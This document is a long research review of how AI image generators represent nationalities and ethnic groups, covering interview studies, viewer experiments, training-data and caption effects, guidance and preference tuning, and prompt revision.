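The pictures most directly affect the people they leave out and the people they caricature. In interviews and small workshops, many of these people were saddened or annoyed by the pictures, though some accepted them. Viewers elsewhere can also get a wrong idea of who lives in a place. In experiments, seeing as few as six pictures could change people's guesses about a group within minutes, but the experiments don't show how long the change lasts.

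### India in place of South Asia

For *AI's Regimes of Representation*, four Google researchers recruited 36 people who knew Pakistan (15), India (13) or Bangladesh (8) well. Seventeen were academics and nine worked in museums, the arts or similar fields. Each person attended two 90-minute focus groups with others from the same country and suggested prompts between the two sessions. The researchers ran the prompts on four image generators and showed each participant four pictures for each of four or five prompts.

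Pakistanis and Bangladeshis complained that India had become the default for the whole region. The "South Asian family" wore clothes that looked Indian to them, including saris with Indian patterns and styling. Indian details appeared even when the prompt named Bangladesh. Pictures for "Bangladeshi Language Day", which honours people killed while campaigning for the Bengali language, contained Hindi text. Pictures of Bangladesh's war of independence showed men in turbans, who reminded one participant of Indian soldiers.

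Something similar happened within India. The "Indian cultural dancers" mostly performed upper-caste dances such as Bharatnatyam, and a Dalit academic in the group noticed that the folk dances of marginalised castes were missing. Even when the prompt asked for a Dalit family celebrating Diwali, the pictures showed upper-caste customs.

There is much less evidence about minorities within Pakistan and Bangladesh. One Pakistani participant wrote that the diversity of class, religion, gender and ethnicity was missing, but gave no example. The Bangladeshi participants mainly objected to their country being confused with India.

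The participants linked the pictures to past experiences. One Bangladeshi had grown up with people assuming they were Indian, and another worried that the children of emigrants would lose their sense of the difference between Bangladeshis and Indians. Foreigners often asked an Indian participant whether her country was full of slums, as in the film *Slumdog Millionaire*. These accounts explain why people expect generated pictures to hurt them, but the harm they describe came from older media and from ignorance. The participants all spoke English, and the researchers think many were urban and upper-class, so poor and rural people, who appear in many of the pictures, were underrepresented.

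### Looking for oneself in 50 pictures

Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024), in *I don't see myself represented here at all*, interviewed 14 users of Stable Diffusion for 45 to 60 minutes each. Each interviewee chose two prompts that matched their own nationality or gender, such as "person from India" and "man from India", and looked at 50 pictures for each prompt. They then ranked 20 pictures from each set by how well the pictures matched their expectations.

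A Canadian man of Asian descent found nobody he identified with in either of his sets of images. An Argentinian man noticed that his country's Black and brown people were missing. A man from an Indian city thought it made sense that most of the pictures looked rural, since most Indians live in the countryside. But he had hoped to see people like himself in one or two of the 50, and found none. More than a third of Indians live in towns and cities, so a proportionate set would have included about 18 city and town dwellers. He was presumably looking for clothes and surroundings that seemed urban, since a photo of someone facing the camera doesn't always show where the person lives.

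A woman from an Indigenous community in Bangladesh saw no women among the pictures of a "person from Bangladesh". She thought the pictures of a "woman from Bangladesh" were fairly accurate, but none showed anyone from her community. "We're small but we're there," she said.

Chance could explain what she saw. Ethnic minorities made up about 1% of the population in Bangladesh's 2022 census, so a random set of 50 people would include none of them about 60% of the time. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the Canadian sets, because nearly a fifth of Canadians have Asian origins. But both people were disappointed, and even a generator that matched the population perfectly would often disappoint members of very small groups. Whether it should show such groups more often than their share of the population is a separate question.

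Other interviewees disliked how the pictures showed them. Stable Diffusion's filter had blacked out 8 of the 50 pictures of a "woman from Venezuela" as too sexual. When the Venezuelan interviewee learned what the black squares meant, she was "too mad to talk" for the first few minutes of the task. She also said the women all had the same nose.

These 14 interviews show how the pictures can hurt people, but they are too few to show how common such reactions are. Ghosh and colleagues interviewed at most two people from any country and don't treat them as spokespeople for it. They also asked 133 online workers to rank pictures of "a person", with no country named. The picture most often ranked near the top was 40th of 50 in similarity to the rest of the set, so the faces that best matched people's expectations were not the generator's most typical ones.

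### Why the Swiss minded less than the Ugandans

Kiden and colleagues compared reactions to AI-generated pictures of eight countries: Ireland, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Korea, Switzerland and Uganda. They gave Google's Gemini 13 prompts for each country, on themes such as breakfast, birthdays and families, and ran each prompt three times, producing 312 pictures. Members of the research team wrote down what they expected to see, then judged the pictures of their own countries. Another 16 people from the same countries did the same, and each national group discussed the results.

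The evaluators saw stereotypes in nearly 75% of the pictures and found about half of those demeaning. The figure might be lower for ordinary viewers, because the study asked directly about stereotypes and some evaluators were its authors. Gemini also seemed to reuse material when similar requests came close together, which may have made the pictures more alike. But the complaints were specific, with five of the eight groups saying the clothes were too heavily patterned or out of date. Pictures of Irish birthday parties showed leprechaun hats and shamrocks.

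The Ugandan evaluators found 60% of their pictures demeaning, the highest share of any group. The pictures showed poor people in the countryside, even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital. One said that a house in 2025 did not have to be a grass-thatched hut. Another feared that such pictures would put off tourists and damage the economy.

The Swiss group said that all of its pictures were stereotyped but none was demeaning. They explained that the pictures matched an idealised Switzerland that the country promotes, partly to attract tourists. Unlike the Ugandans, they therefore expected stereotypes to help tourism rather than harm it.

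Kiden and colleagues suggest that the Swiss were less concerned because they felt their country had more control over its image. That is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that the Swiss stereotype is flattering and the Ugandan one is not. The Swiss also reported neutral feelings about the pictures, so they seem to have tolerated the stereotype more than enjoyed it. A handful of people can't accept a stereotype on behalf of everyone in Switzerland, especially the people it leaves out.

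Tolerance can also depend on where people live. The Irish participants laughed at pictures of families gazing fondly at pints of Guinness. But those who lived abroad minded the pictures more than those in Ireland did, because the pictures reminded them of slights they had experienced as foreigners.

### Who is on the panel?

The Swiss disagreed instead about whether the details of each picture fitted together. Kiden and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance. The Swiss scored −0.26 on this question, which is worse than chance, but agreed perfectly, with a score of 1, on whether the pictures were stereotyped and whether they were demeaning.

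When asked for a picture of a person in Switzerland, Gemini drew someone in lederhosen from Bavaria, in southern Germany. Two French-speaking Swiss evaluators rated the picture 5 and 4 on a five-point scale of coherence, while the only German speaker rated it 1. A majority vote would have approved the picture. A panel of only French speakers would have agreed, and researchers might have taken that agreement as a sign of reliable ratings.

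A national panel can miss the erasure of a group in the same way if it has no members from that group. If researchers picked three Singapore residents at random, the panel would include no Malays about 65% of the time. With 15 residents, the chance would fall to 11%, but a group making up 1% of the population would still be absent from 86% of panels. Researchers therefore have to recruit people from small groups deliberately and give their objections weight even if everyone else on the panel disagrees.

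Whether someone objects to an image depends on more than nationality. In the Nigerian group, the only woman, who was also the only member still living in Nigeria, found one picture demeaning, while the two men were happy with it. In the South Korean group, the youngest member objected to faces with double eyelids, a feature associated with the country's beauty standards, while two members aged 57 did not. Participants in the focus groups for *AI's Regimes of Representation* also overlooked some problems that others raised. Those from an oppressed caste described the stereotypes of Dalits in detail, while others didn't mention them. The Indian groups said less than the Pakistanis and Bangladeshis about how Indian the pictures of South Asia looked.

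Low agreement among raters can mean that the panel is varied enough to notice different problems, or that the questions were vague or the raters careless. Researchers therefore need to ask raters for their reasons as well as their scores.

Some groups are particularly easy to overlook. Before the eight-country study, Kiden and colleagues held three workshops with 34 people. One participant, a Rohingya man from Myanmar, said he had tried almost every AI platform with precise descriptions of his people and got faces and objects that looked very different. A panel of Myanmar citizens might never have raised this, because Myanmar denies citizenship to most Rohingya. This is only one person's account, but it describes a more serious failure than being left out of default images, because he had asked for his group by name.

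Other users could get the picture they wanted, but only with extra work. In the workshops, "standard breakfast" almost always produced bacon and eggs, while a breakfast from north-east India took several attempts. Kiden and colleagues report that people from minority cultures generally needed more attempts, but give no counts.

Not everyone wants to be included, however, and inclusion could harm communities that would rather be absent. One workshop participant suggested that generators should refuse to depict small communities that don't want AI companies to use their data. In the South Asian focus groups, some people wondered whether opting out altogether would be better.

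### Positive pictures or realistic ones?

Members of the same group can also disagree about what a good picture would look like. Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, studied such disagreements with 37 people in India (15), Pakistan (11) and Sri Lanka (11). The participants wrote prompts about their own cultures, judged the pictures individually, and then discussed them in workshops of about four hours.

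The word "thick" comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink includes only the fact that one eye closed, while a thick description includes whether it was a flirtation, a secret signal or a joke. A thin evaluation of an image covers whether it contains the right things, such as the correct tower, while a thick evaluation covers what those things mean to people who know the place.

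The participants judged the pictures in five ways:

- whether objects such as landmarks were correct
- whether things they expected to see were missing
- whether details belonged to the right region or community
- whether everything in the picture fitted together
- what the picture implied about the people in it

A picture can seem wrong even when everything in it is possible. For example, one Pakistani participant said that women go to the Press Club to protest, but the women in the picture wore jewellery and looked as if they were on a picnic.

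In the Pakistani workshop, one participant asked whether the group wanted AI to make their cities look "very clean", with no electricity poles. Another said that officials and ambassadors would want whitewashed pictures, but that the group wanted the stray cats and the poles. A positive picture counters the stereotype of a backward country, but it leaves out things residents recognise as part of their lives.

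Participants also disagreed about women's clothes. One defended traditional dress, arguing that the pictures should represent the culture and not a small minority of women. Another replied that every picture already showed the same culture, and that one in four could show a woman from a more modern part of society. People don't always want the pictures to look like themselves, as the first participant had earlier said they wouldn't expect a crop top in a picture of a bazaar, "even though that is very me".

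In Western countries and much of India, a woman in a hijab may make a set of pictures more diverse. But Muslims are the majority in Kashmir, so a generator that always added hijabs for diversity would reinforce the local default. A participant from Kashmir instead wanted pictures of "a Kashmiri woman" to include Muslims without hijabs and women who weren't Muslim.

Qadri and colleagues conclude that there is no objective ideal of representation, and that the people depicted should help decide what to measure. Their evidence supports the second point well, because outsiders would probably have missed most of these problems. But it doesn't show what a developer should do when the people depicted disagree. A varied set of pictures, such as one with both clean streets and streets with stray cats, could satisfy both sides of some disputes. The developer would still have to choose how often each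 appears, and a user who gets only one picture won't see both.

Local knowledge has limits as well. When the Pakistani group discussed the Nauroz festival, one person described ten days of celebrations with egg-breaking contests in Skardu, and another described music and sports. A third had never heard of the festival in Lahore or Karachi.

### What viewers come to believe

One Pakistani participant complained that everyone in the pictures had a beard, and pointed out that a man in the workshop didn't have one. People in the group worried that such pictures would spread a narrow idea of Pakistanis. AlDahoul and colleagues tested a similar worry in the United States, using pictures of Middle Eastern people.

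Stable Diffusion XL generated Middle Eastern faces with an average facial similarity of 0.61. The researchers modified the model to make faces less alike, and the average fell to 0.41. This gave the researchers both uniform and varied pictures of Middle Eastern people.

US residents whose first language was English took part in four experiments, two about Middle Eastern people and two about occupations. They looked at six pictures, answered questions about each one, and then estimated a percentage. For each question, another 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any pictures.

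| What participants estimated | Uniform pictures | Varied pictures | Effect of uniform pictures, compared with seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Middle Eastern men with beards | Six bearded men | Men with different amounts of facial hair | Higher estimate |
| Share of Middle Eastern women who cover their heads | Six women with covered heads | Three covered, three uncovered | Higher estimate |
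| Share of men in a US occupation, such as accountant | Six men | Three men, three women | Higher estimate |
| Share of White people in a US occupation, such as chef | Six White people | One person from each of six racial groups | No significant change |

The varied pictures lowered the estimates on all four questions. It made no significant difference whether the researchers said that AI or an artist had made the pictures. An "AI-generated" label may therefore do little to protect viewers, although the experiments could have missed a small effect.

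The size of the changes is less clear. The text of the 2024 preprint, which was published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, gives their direction and whether they were significant, but not how large they were. To choose the number of participants, AlDahoul and colleagues assumed an effect of 0.5 standard deviations, which would be 10 percentage points if people's estimates had a standard deviation of 20 points.

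The experiments also recorded participants' estimates only right after they saw the pictures, not days or weeks later. Participants had just described each man's facial hair, which drew attention to beards, so some may simply have repeated what they had seen. Because they stated their beliefs openly, the results do not measure implicit bias, the automatic associations that people may not be aware of.

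A lower estimate isn't necessarily more accurate. AlDahoul and colleagues describe the varied pictures as reducing bias, but they don't compare the estimates with the real share of Middle Eastern women who cover their heads. That share differs greatly between countries. If it were 70% in one of them, a set of pictures in which half the women had uncovered heads could make people underestimate it. The experiments show that pictures can influence beliefs, but not that varied pictures make those beliefs more accurate.

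The comparison group saw no pictures, so just looking at pictures and answering questions could have had some effect. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment with a better control. Some participants saw 100 Stable Diffusion pictures of financial managers, 85% of them White men, and others saw 100 abstract fractal patterns of the same size.

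People also choose which generated pictures to publish, and their choices affect what others see. *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* reports five experiments on such choices with 2,994 US adults. Participants made fewer biased choices when fewer of the options were stereotyped, but awareness of the problem alone didn't stop them from choosing harmless stereotypes. A picture like the idealised Switzerland could therefore spread easily, because few people would see a reason to reject it.

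### Harms that remain unmeasured

Some of the most serious harms that people fear are still predictions. The Ugandan evaluators worried about tourism, but Kiden and colleagues didn't measure whether the pictures changed anyone's travel plans. AlDahoul and colleagues warn, based on a general theory of how people compare themselves with others, that stereotyped pictures could lower the self-esteem of the people they depict. Their experiments asked US residents about other people and didn't measure self-esteem.

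They also generated 10,000 pictures of "a terrorist" with Stable Diffusion XL. Middle Eastern people were the most common group, and none of the pictures showed a White person. This is clear evidence of a demeaning association. The experiments about beards and head coverings can't show whether seeing these pictures makes anyone treat Middle Eastern people worse.

Another fear is that generated pictures will end up in the training data of later models and make their defaults even narrower. This would happen only if the generated pictures got past developers' filters, made up a noticeable share of the new data, and were less varied than the photographs they displaced. Because this depends on what goes into the training data, interviews with the people depicted and short experiments on viewers can't test it.

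## Why does one group come to stand for everyone?

The range of people a generator shows by default can narrow at several stages. Some groups appear in more photographs online, and captions name the ethnicity or country of some people but not of others. Developers filter the captioned photographs, and guidance exaggerates what the generator has learned from them. Developers also tune the generator towards pictures people prefer, and in many products a language model rewrites the prompt. Researchers have measured the imbalance in the photographs directly, and a study from September 2026 isolates the effect of prompt rewriting. Most of the evidence for the stages in between is indirect.

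### Which photographs are online

The companies behind the leading commercial generators reveal little about their training data, so researchers study public collections instead. In LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned web images, Girrbach and colleagues found about 200 million people who were large enough in the picture to label. Their classifier labelled about 28% of them White, roughly four times the share labelled Black, the next largest group. It found no clear sign of race for more than half, so people labelled White made up at least 56% of those with a racial label.

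Human labellers found a similar imbalance in a smaller collection. Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023), in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, had three people label each of 35,347 figures in Google's Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million web images. They labelled 62.5% of the figures White, and every other group made up between 0.6% and 10%. White men appeared 13,651 times and Black women 823 times.

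Neither collection is a random sample of the web. OpenAI collected images to train CLIP, the network that matches images with captions, by searching for words that appear at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. This method probably favours people and things that English speakers write about.

Girrbach and colleagues also tested whether imbalances in the data carry over into the models. For each of more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they calculated how often images captioned with that word showed women. They then had two early versions of Stable Diffusion draw 100 pictures for each word. The share of women in the data predicted about 64% of the variation in the share of women in the generated pictures. This is good evidence that the data matter, although the researchers didn't retrain a model on different data to confirm it. The same analysis for race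 was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't White.

The training photographs can't easily explain the most extreme defaults. Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew White people in 56.7% of Gupta and Brown's occupation pictures, which is close to White people's share of the labelled people in LAION-400M. But in Balestri's audit of two commercial products, the classification software labelled nearly everyone as White. Gemini also drew mostly women, while LAION-400M contains more men than women (42% against 35%, with the rest mixed or unclear). Google may have trained Gemini on very different photographs, or a later step may have changed the balance.

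### Who gets named in a caption

Linguists call a category marked when speakers give it a special label, and unmarked when they leave it unstated. "Lioness" marks the female, for example, while "lion" can mean a male or any lion. Sociologists have extended the idea to people. In a mostly white country, someone might describe a white man on a bench as "a man on a bench" and an Asian man as "an Asian man on a bench".

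Captions that name ethnicity mainly for minorities can make the majority even more dominant among images described with a general word such as "person". Suppose 60% of the people in a collection are White, and the captions name the ethnicity of half of the others but never of White people. Of every 100 people, 60 White people and 20 others would then have captions that don't mention ethnicity. If a generator learned what "a person" looks like from those captions, 75% of its examples would be White.

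In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (2022), Robert Wolfe and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington looked for this pattern in CLIP. They used FairFace, a set of 86,744 face photographs with labels for seven racial groups. For each photograph, they compared the label "a photo of a person" with seven labels that named a race, such as "a photo of a Black person", and recorded which label CLIP matched best.

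CLIP assigned the label without a race to 47.9% of the White faces. It assigned that label to less than 17% of the faces in each of the other six groups, and to 5% or less in five of them. CLIP also left gender unmarked more often for men (26.7%) than for women (15.2%), and was much more likely to mark the age of children and people over 70 than that of people in their thirties. Overall, it used the fewest labels for White men between young adulthood and middle age.

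Even so, slightly more than half of the White faces best matched a racial label. When *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) repeated the test on three sets of faces, White faces best matched a label that didn't mention race 51%, 54% and 33% of the time. The rate was clearly lower for the other groups in only two of the three sets. Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022) found that the more closely CLIP associated a face with "White", the more closely it associated that face with "person".

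Wolfe and Caliskan also found that CLIP scored real photographs of White people as less alike (average similarity 0.573) than those of Black people (0.604) or Indian people (0.626). When audits use CLIP to measure how alike the images within a group are, part of the similarity they find may therefore come from CLIP itself.

In *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) tested whether such models equate being American with being White. They showed a model called BLIP 597 photographs of Asian, Black, Latino and White volunteers, all recruited in the United States, and asked whether each person was American. It answered yes for 97% of the White volunteers, 68% of the Black ones, 61% of the Latino ones and 3% of the Asian ones.

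BLIP also generated captions for the photographs. None mentioned the race of a White volunteer, but up to 36% of the captions for Asian volunteers and up to 18% of those for Black volunteers mentioned race. BLIP learned to write captions largely from human ones, so this suggests that people who caption web photographs also don't mention when someone is White. This evidence is indirect, and a direct test would count how often the original captions mention each group's ethnicity.

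The two researchers then gave each photograph to an early image generator that used CLIP to steer the picture towards "an American person". Skin became lighter in the pictures of volunteers of every race, and a patch of forehead became 35% brighter for Black volunteers. The generator was trained on artworks, so photographic generators may not lighten skin by the same amount. But Ghosh and Caliskan later found a similar tendency towards light skin in Stable Diffusion.

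Some datasets also remove information from captions. Conceptual Captions replaced names with general words, so "Harrison Ford" became "actor". A generator trained on the edited caption learns to associate his appearance with actors in general, although the original caption named one man.

Captions that name a country can favour a different group. People seldom write "Indian" under a photograph of a colleague in a Mumbai office, but a tourist may well write it under a photograph of a holy man in a turban. If this happens often, "an Indian person" will mostly caption photographs of holy men, even if far more photographs show Indian office workers. This is a plausible explanation for Midjourney's old men in turbans, but confirming it would require a count of real captions.

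The themes that Girrbach and colleagues found in LAION-400M fit this explanation. They used machine-written descriptions of the people in the images to find the topics most closely tied to each group. For South Asians, these included Indian religions, Bollywood and the sport of kabaddi, and for Southeast Asians, they included markets and Buddhism. For White people, they were general subjects such as ageing, pregnancy and flowers. However, the method exaggerates the contrast. The researchers trained their race classifier on photographs whose captions contained words linked to each group, such as country names. The classifier may therefore be more likely to recognise someone as South Asian when regional clothing or a cricket match is visible.

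### Which captioned photographs survive the filters

Developers discard many of the images they collect. For LAION-400M, they used CLIP to score how well each image matched its caption, then removed low-scoring pairs, duplicates and low-quality images. CLIP, the network that leaves White people unmarked, therefore influenced which photographs later models learned from.

Such a filter could favour traditional dress. When Alsudais used CLIP and two other models to score generated pictures against prompts that named a country, pictures with traditional dress scored higher. If CLIP scores real photographs the same way, a photograph of a Nigerian in a business suit is more likely to fall below the threshold than one of a Nigerian in a head tie. The size of the effect would depend on the threshold, because a lenient one would keep both photographs.

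The evidence that removing duplicates can matter is firmer. To save money on training, developers often discard images with similar content as well as exact copies. *FairDeDup* (2024) compared two ways of doing this on LAION-400M, one of which considered demographic fairness. Models trained on the fairer selection consistently scored better on fairness tests with two sets of photographs of people, and about as well on ordinary tasks. Both selections came from the same collection, so the choice of what to discard made the difference. But these models match images with text, as CLIP does, and an image generator might respond differently.

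### How guidance exaggerates small differences

Guidance can turn a modest difference in captions into a set of images that nearly all show one group. At each step of generation, the network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it. The program multiplies the difference between them by the guidance setting *w* and adds the result to the estimate made without the prompt. At *w* = 1, this gives the estimate made with the prompt. Higher settings exaggerate whatever the prompt changed.

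Each noise estimate corresponds to a direction in which pictures become more probable. Write *x* for a picture and *c* for its caption. Guidance then steers towards pictures with a high value of

log p(x) + w × [log p(x | c) − log p(x)]

By Bayes' rule, the part in brackets equals log p(c | x) − log p(c). The last term is the same for every picture, so it has no effect on which pictures are favoured. Removing the logarithms shows that a picture's probability is proportional to p(x) × p(c | x)^w. If all the pictures of a group are equally likely to have the caption, adding them up gives the group's share:

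share of group ∝ p(group) × p(caption | group)^w

The first factor is how common the group is in the photographs. The second is how often its photographs have the caption, and only this factor becomes more important as *w* rises.

Suppose Group A appears in 50% of all photographs, and 0.2% of those name a certain country. Group B appears in only 1%, but 5% of those name the country. The remaining photographs show other people and never name it.

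| Guidance setting (w) | Weight of group A | Weight of group B | B's share of the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.001 | 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.5 × 0.002² = 0.000002 | 0.01 × 0.05² = 0.000025 | 93% |
| 3 | 0.5 × 0.002³ = 0.000000004 | 0.01 × 0.05³ = 0.00000125 | 99.7% |

Group A appears in 50 times as many photographs as B, but B's photographs are 25 times as likely to name the country. Without extra guidance, A still gets two thirds of the images. At *w* = 2, B's advantage in naming is squared to 625, which outweighs A's 50-fold advantage in numbers. A distinctive minority can therefore displace a majority even though the generator was trained on far more photographs of the majority.

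The difference in how often captions name the country doesn't have to be so large. Suppose that photographs of Singaporeans matched the resident population, with 73.9% Chinese people and 13.5% Malays. At *w* = 1, Malays would outnumber Chinese people in the generated images only if captions for their photographs were at least 5.5 times as likely to mention Singapore. That threshold falls to 2.3 times at *w* = 2 and to 1.25 times at *w* = 7.5, a common setting for early versions of Stable Diffusion. If captions mentioned Singapore equally often for both groups, guidance would leave their ratio unchanged.

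The same calculation can explain why costumes appear so often. Suppose that a fifth of group B's photographs show festival dress and that 17% of these are labelled with the country's name, compared with 2% of B's other photographs. The average for the group is still 5%. At *w* = 1, 68% of the images of B would show festival dress, and at *w* = 2, 95% would. Guidance can thus make one group represent a country and also make its members look more alike.

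Real guided sampling only approximates this formula, because the program applies the push at every noise level and the network's estimates contain errors. Products also use different guidance methods, and some fast models don't make a separate estimate without the prompt. The formula therefore predicts the direction of the effect more reliably than its size. A full test of the explanation would need to measure how often real captions name a country for each group, and each group's share of the images at several guidance settings.

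In their study of American identity, Wolfe and Caliskan had CLIP rank photographs by how well they matched "a photo of someone who lives in" each US state. Among the 108 best matches, Black and Asian people were generally overrepresented relative to the state's population, and White people were underrepresented. The researchers concluded that CLIP reflects how people describe places as well as who lives there.

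But the photographs being ranked showed equal numbers of Asian, Black, Latino and White volunteers. Choosing 108 of them at random would have given about 25% Asian people for every state, far above the Asian share of the US population, so some of the over-representation comes from the study's design. The stronger result is that the groups' shares rose and fell with their census shares from state to state, which shows that CLIP had learned something about where people live.

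### How tuning to people's preferences could narrow the range

After a generator has learned from captioned photographs, developers often tune it to make pictures that people like. Raters see two pictures for the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers train a second model to score pictures by how likely raters are to choose them, then adjust the generator so that its pictures score higher.

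Tuning can turn a mild preference among raters into a large imbalance between groups. One common method aims to make each picture's new probability proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where *r* is the picture's predicted score and a smaller β means stronger tuning. Suppose a generator draws two groups equally often, and raters prefer the picture of the first group in 60% of comparisons. The usual way of converting choices into scores gives the first group an advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The first group's share would then rise from 50% to 60% with β = 1, and to about 98% with β = 0.1.

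Tuning an image generator to raters' preferences could make one group more common in its images, even if the raters have no view about race. They might prefer smooth skin, youth or warm lighting, and the generator could meet those preferences by drawing more people of one age or group. Developers could limit this effect by checking each group's share of the images during tuning.

The ages of the people in generated pictures are consistent with this explanation. In the collection that Garcia and colleagues labelled, people aged 30 to 64 were the largest age group, at 45.6%. Yet most of the models that Wei and colleagues tested, and both products in Balestri's audit, drew mainly young adults. However, Balestri cites research in which general image searches for people returned mainly younger people with light skin, so young people may already be over-represented in some training data.

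OpenAI's and Google's products have opposite gender defaults, which also suggests that each company's choices matter, but those choices could concern the photographs, the tuning or the hidden rewriting of prompts. The four generations of Stable Diffusion that Gupta and Brown compared don't separate these causes either, because the developers changed the design and training along with any tuning. To isolate the effect of preference tuning, someone would have to run the same prompts on one model before and after it. Until then, preference tuning is a plausible cause of narrow defaults, but there is little direct evidence for it.

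### What prompt revision adds

Prompt revision can add a stereotype of the place, such as the "traditional" attire that DALL-E 3 added in Alsudais's study. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, examined the practice on a much larger scale and tested whether the added words change the pictures.

The researchers built WORLDVIEW, a set of 8,960 prompts. It starts with 280 everyday subjects in English, such as "a living room", "a lawyer" and "a family", with 20 for each of 14 themes. For the other 8,680 prompts, the researchers named a place and translated the prompt into a language used there, and native speakers checked the translations. The set covers 15 languages and 31 combinations of language and place. Switzerland, for example, appears in German, French and Italian.

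The researchers sent all the prompts to DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT Image 1.5 in April 2026. These systems return the revised prompt to software developers. They got a revised prompt and a picture for 8,808 to 8,960 prompts per system. Most of DALL-E 3's refusals concerned politics. It refused 72% of the political prompts about mainland China, compared with less than 17% for the English-speaking places.

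The additions were sometimes absurd. DALL-E 3 rewrote a request for an opposition politician in Australia to include the Sydney Opera House and a koala in a eucalyptus tree. When asked for a person doing sports in Egypt, it placed the person beside the Nile, with the pyramids in the background.

Urman and colleagues first measured how much the revised prompt for a subject changed when the original prompt named a place. They converted the revised prompts with and without a place to embeddings and subtracted their cosine similarity from 1, so a higher score means a larger change. The United States had the lowest average score in all three systems (0.21 to 0.31), followed by Britain (0.24 to 0.35). Prompts in Finnish about Finland had the highest, at up to 0.47, and Middle Eastern and North African places also scored high. The revised prompts for a subject with no stated location, such as a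 living room, were therefore most like those for an American one.

A high score isn't a fault in itself, since a living room in Cairo should differ from one in Chicago. The researchers therefore also measured whether a system added the same few words whatever the subject. Their flattening score is the average of two shares:

- the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive of the place
- the share of prompts to which the system added at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words

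Switzerland and Finland scored highest. For these places, at least one of the ten words appeared in 77% to 96% of the revised prompts, including many about subjects such as politics and advertising. Finland's words included "snow", "pine" and "birch", and Switzerland's included "alps" and "chalet". Egypt got pyramids and the galabeya, a loose robe, while Saudi Arabia got deserts and the thobe, a white robe.

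The ranking depends somewhat on the formula. Urman and colleagues say that flattening requires both shares to be high, but the formula averages them, so a high share can make up for a low one. Only 15% to 22% of the vocabulary for the top-scoring places was distinctive. A place with shares of 20% and 90% scores 0.55, above one with 40% and 50%, which scores 0.45. Multiplying the two shares would reverse the order. The claim that Switzerland and Finland are flattened most therefore depends on the formula, though a few words appear in nearly every Swiss or Finnish prompt whichever formula is used.

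Finding similar stereotypes in the revised prompts and the pictures wouldn't prove that the revisions affected the pictures, because the image model could have produced the same stereotype, such as a koala, on its own. The researchers therefore gave English prompts about the United States, Britain, Australia and India, and GPT Image's revisions of them, to two image models that don't revise prompts. They used SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev and kept all other settings the same. A vision-language model described each picture, and the researchers compared the descriptions.

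The table shows how often some words appeared in the descriptions of Flux's pictures.

| Place in the prompt | Word in the description | Original prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | jack (as in Union Jack) | 11.7% | 39.8% |
| Britain | rain | 0% | 8.8% |
| Australia | desert | 0% | 14.3% |
| India | kurta (a long, loose shirt) | 7.8% | 16.7% |
| United States | suburban | 1.8% | 12.9% |

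With the revised prompts, 13 to 15 words per model became significantly more common in the descriptions of the pictures, and only one or two became less common. This is strong evidence that the revised wording causes some of the stereotypes, because each pair of pictures came from the same image model and differed only in the prompt. The model that wrote the descriptions could have missed or misread some details, but the researchers informally checked 150 descriptions and found no invented cultural details.

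The revised prompts also made the pictures differ more from those with no stated place. The increase was significant for all four places in Flux and for all but India in SDXL. The image models drew bindis and dhotis (a traditional wrapped garment) for India even from the original prompts, so removing the revision step would remove only some of the Indian stereotypes.

The flattening scores for the pictures rose too, by 51.5% for Flux's pictures of Britain. But these scores aren't comparable with those for the revised prompts. Several are above 1, which is impossible for an average of two shares, so the researchers seem to have added the shares instead.

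Urman and colleagues limited the main comparison to English because the language of a prompt can itself change the picture. In a smaller test on Switzerland, they separated the effect of language from the effect of prompt revision. They compared pictures from German, French or Italian prompts with pictures from the same prompts in English, and then with pictures from revised English prompts. Revision added lederhosen and fondue, while the change of language was associated with unrelated things such as billboards and stovetops. *SoS* (2026) also studied the effect of language, using seven image models and prompts about 171 cultural identities in 14 languages.

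The results may not match what users of ChatGPT or Gemini see. For GPT Image, Urman and colleagues used a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, to rewrite the prompts because it was cheap, and a larger one might add fewer clichés. All three systems also came from OpenAI or Google. They had planned to include xAI's generator, but the company stopped returning revised prompts around March 2026.

Prompt revision also can't explain everything in the products themselves. On average, 33% to 46% of the most distinctive words in descriptions of their pictures were also among the most distinctive words in the revised prompts. The rest may have come from the image model or from less distinctive wording in the revision. Many downloadable models with narrow defaults have no revision step.

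WORLDVIEW provides better evidence about clothes and scenery than about ethnic groups, because the researchers didn't count the people in the pictures by ethnicity. The revised prompts show that rewriting can broaden the ethnic mix while narrowing the setting. DALL-E 3 rewrote "a family" as an East Asian mother, a Caucasian father and three children of three other ethnicities, probably because of deliberate instructions to diversify people. For prompts about China, the list of the most distinctive words in its revisions began with four ethnic groups: Han, Uighur, Hui and Zhuang. The top ten words for China in the two newer systems included dragons, noodles and skyscrapers, but no ethnic groups.

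## Which population should the images match?

No single population suits every request. The case for census shares is strongest when a large set of pictures shows ordinary life in a country, but a set of four that follows them will usually leave out a small group. Including that group in every set makes it look larger than it is. Workforce figures, the user's own community and the historical record suit narrower purposes.

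Measuring a model's output and comparing it with real populations can't settle which population the images should match. Zheng and colleagues call this the missing-target problem and illustrate it with text rather than images. They asked six language models to invent a chief executive in the United States 30 times each, and between 77% and 100% of the characters were women, depending on the model. Women are 33.0% of American chief executives and 49.8% of American residents, and an equal split would make them 50%. All six models exceeded all three figures, yet someone who wants fiction to make up for decades of male executives might approve.

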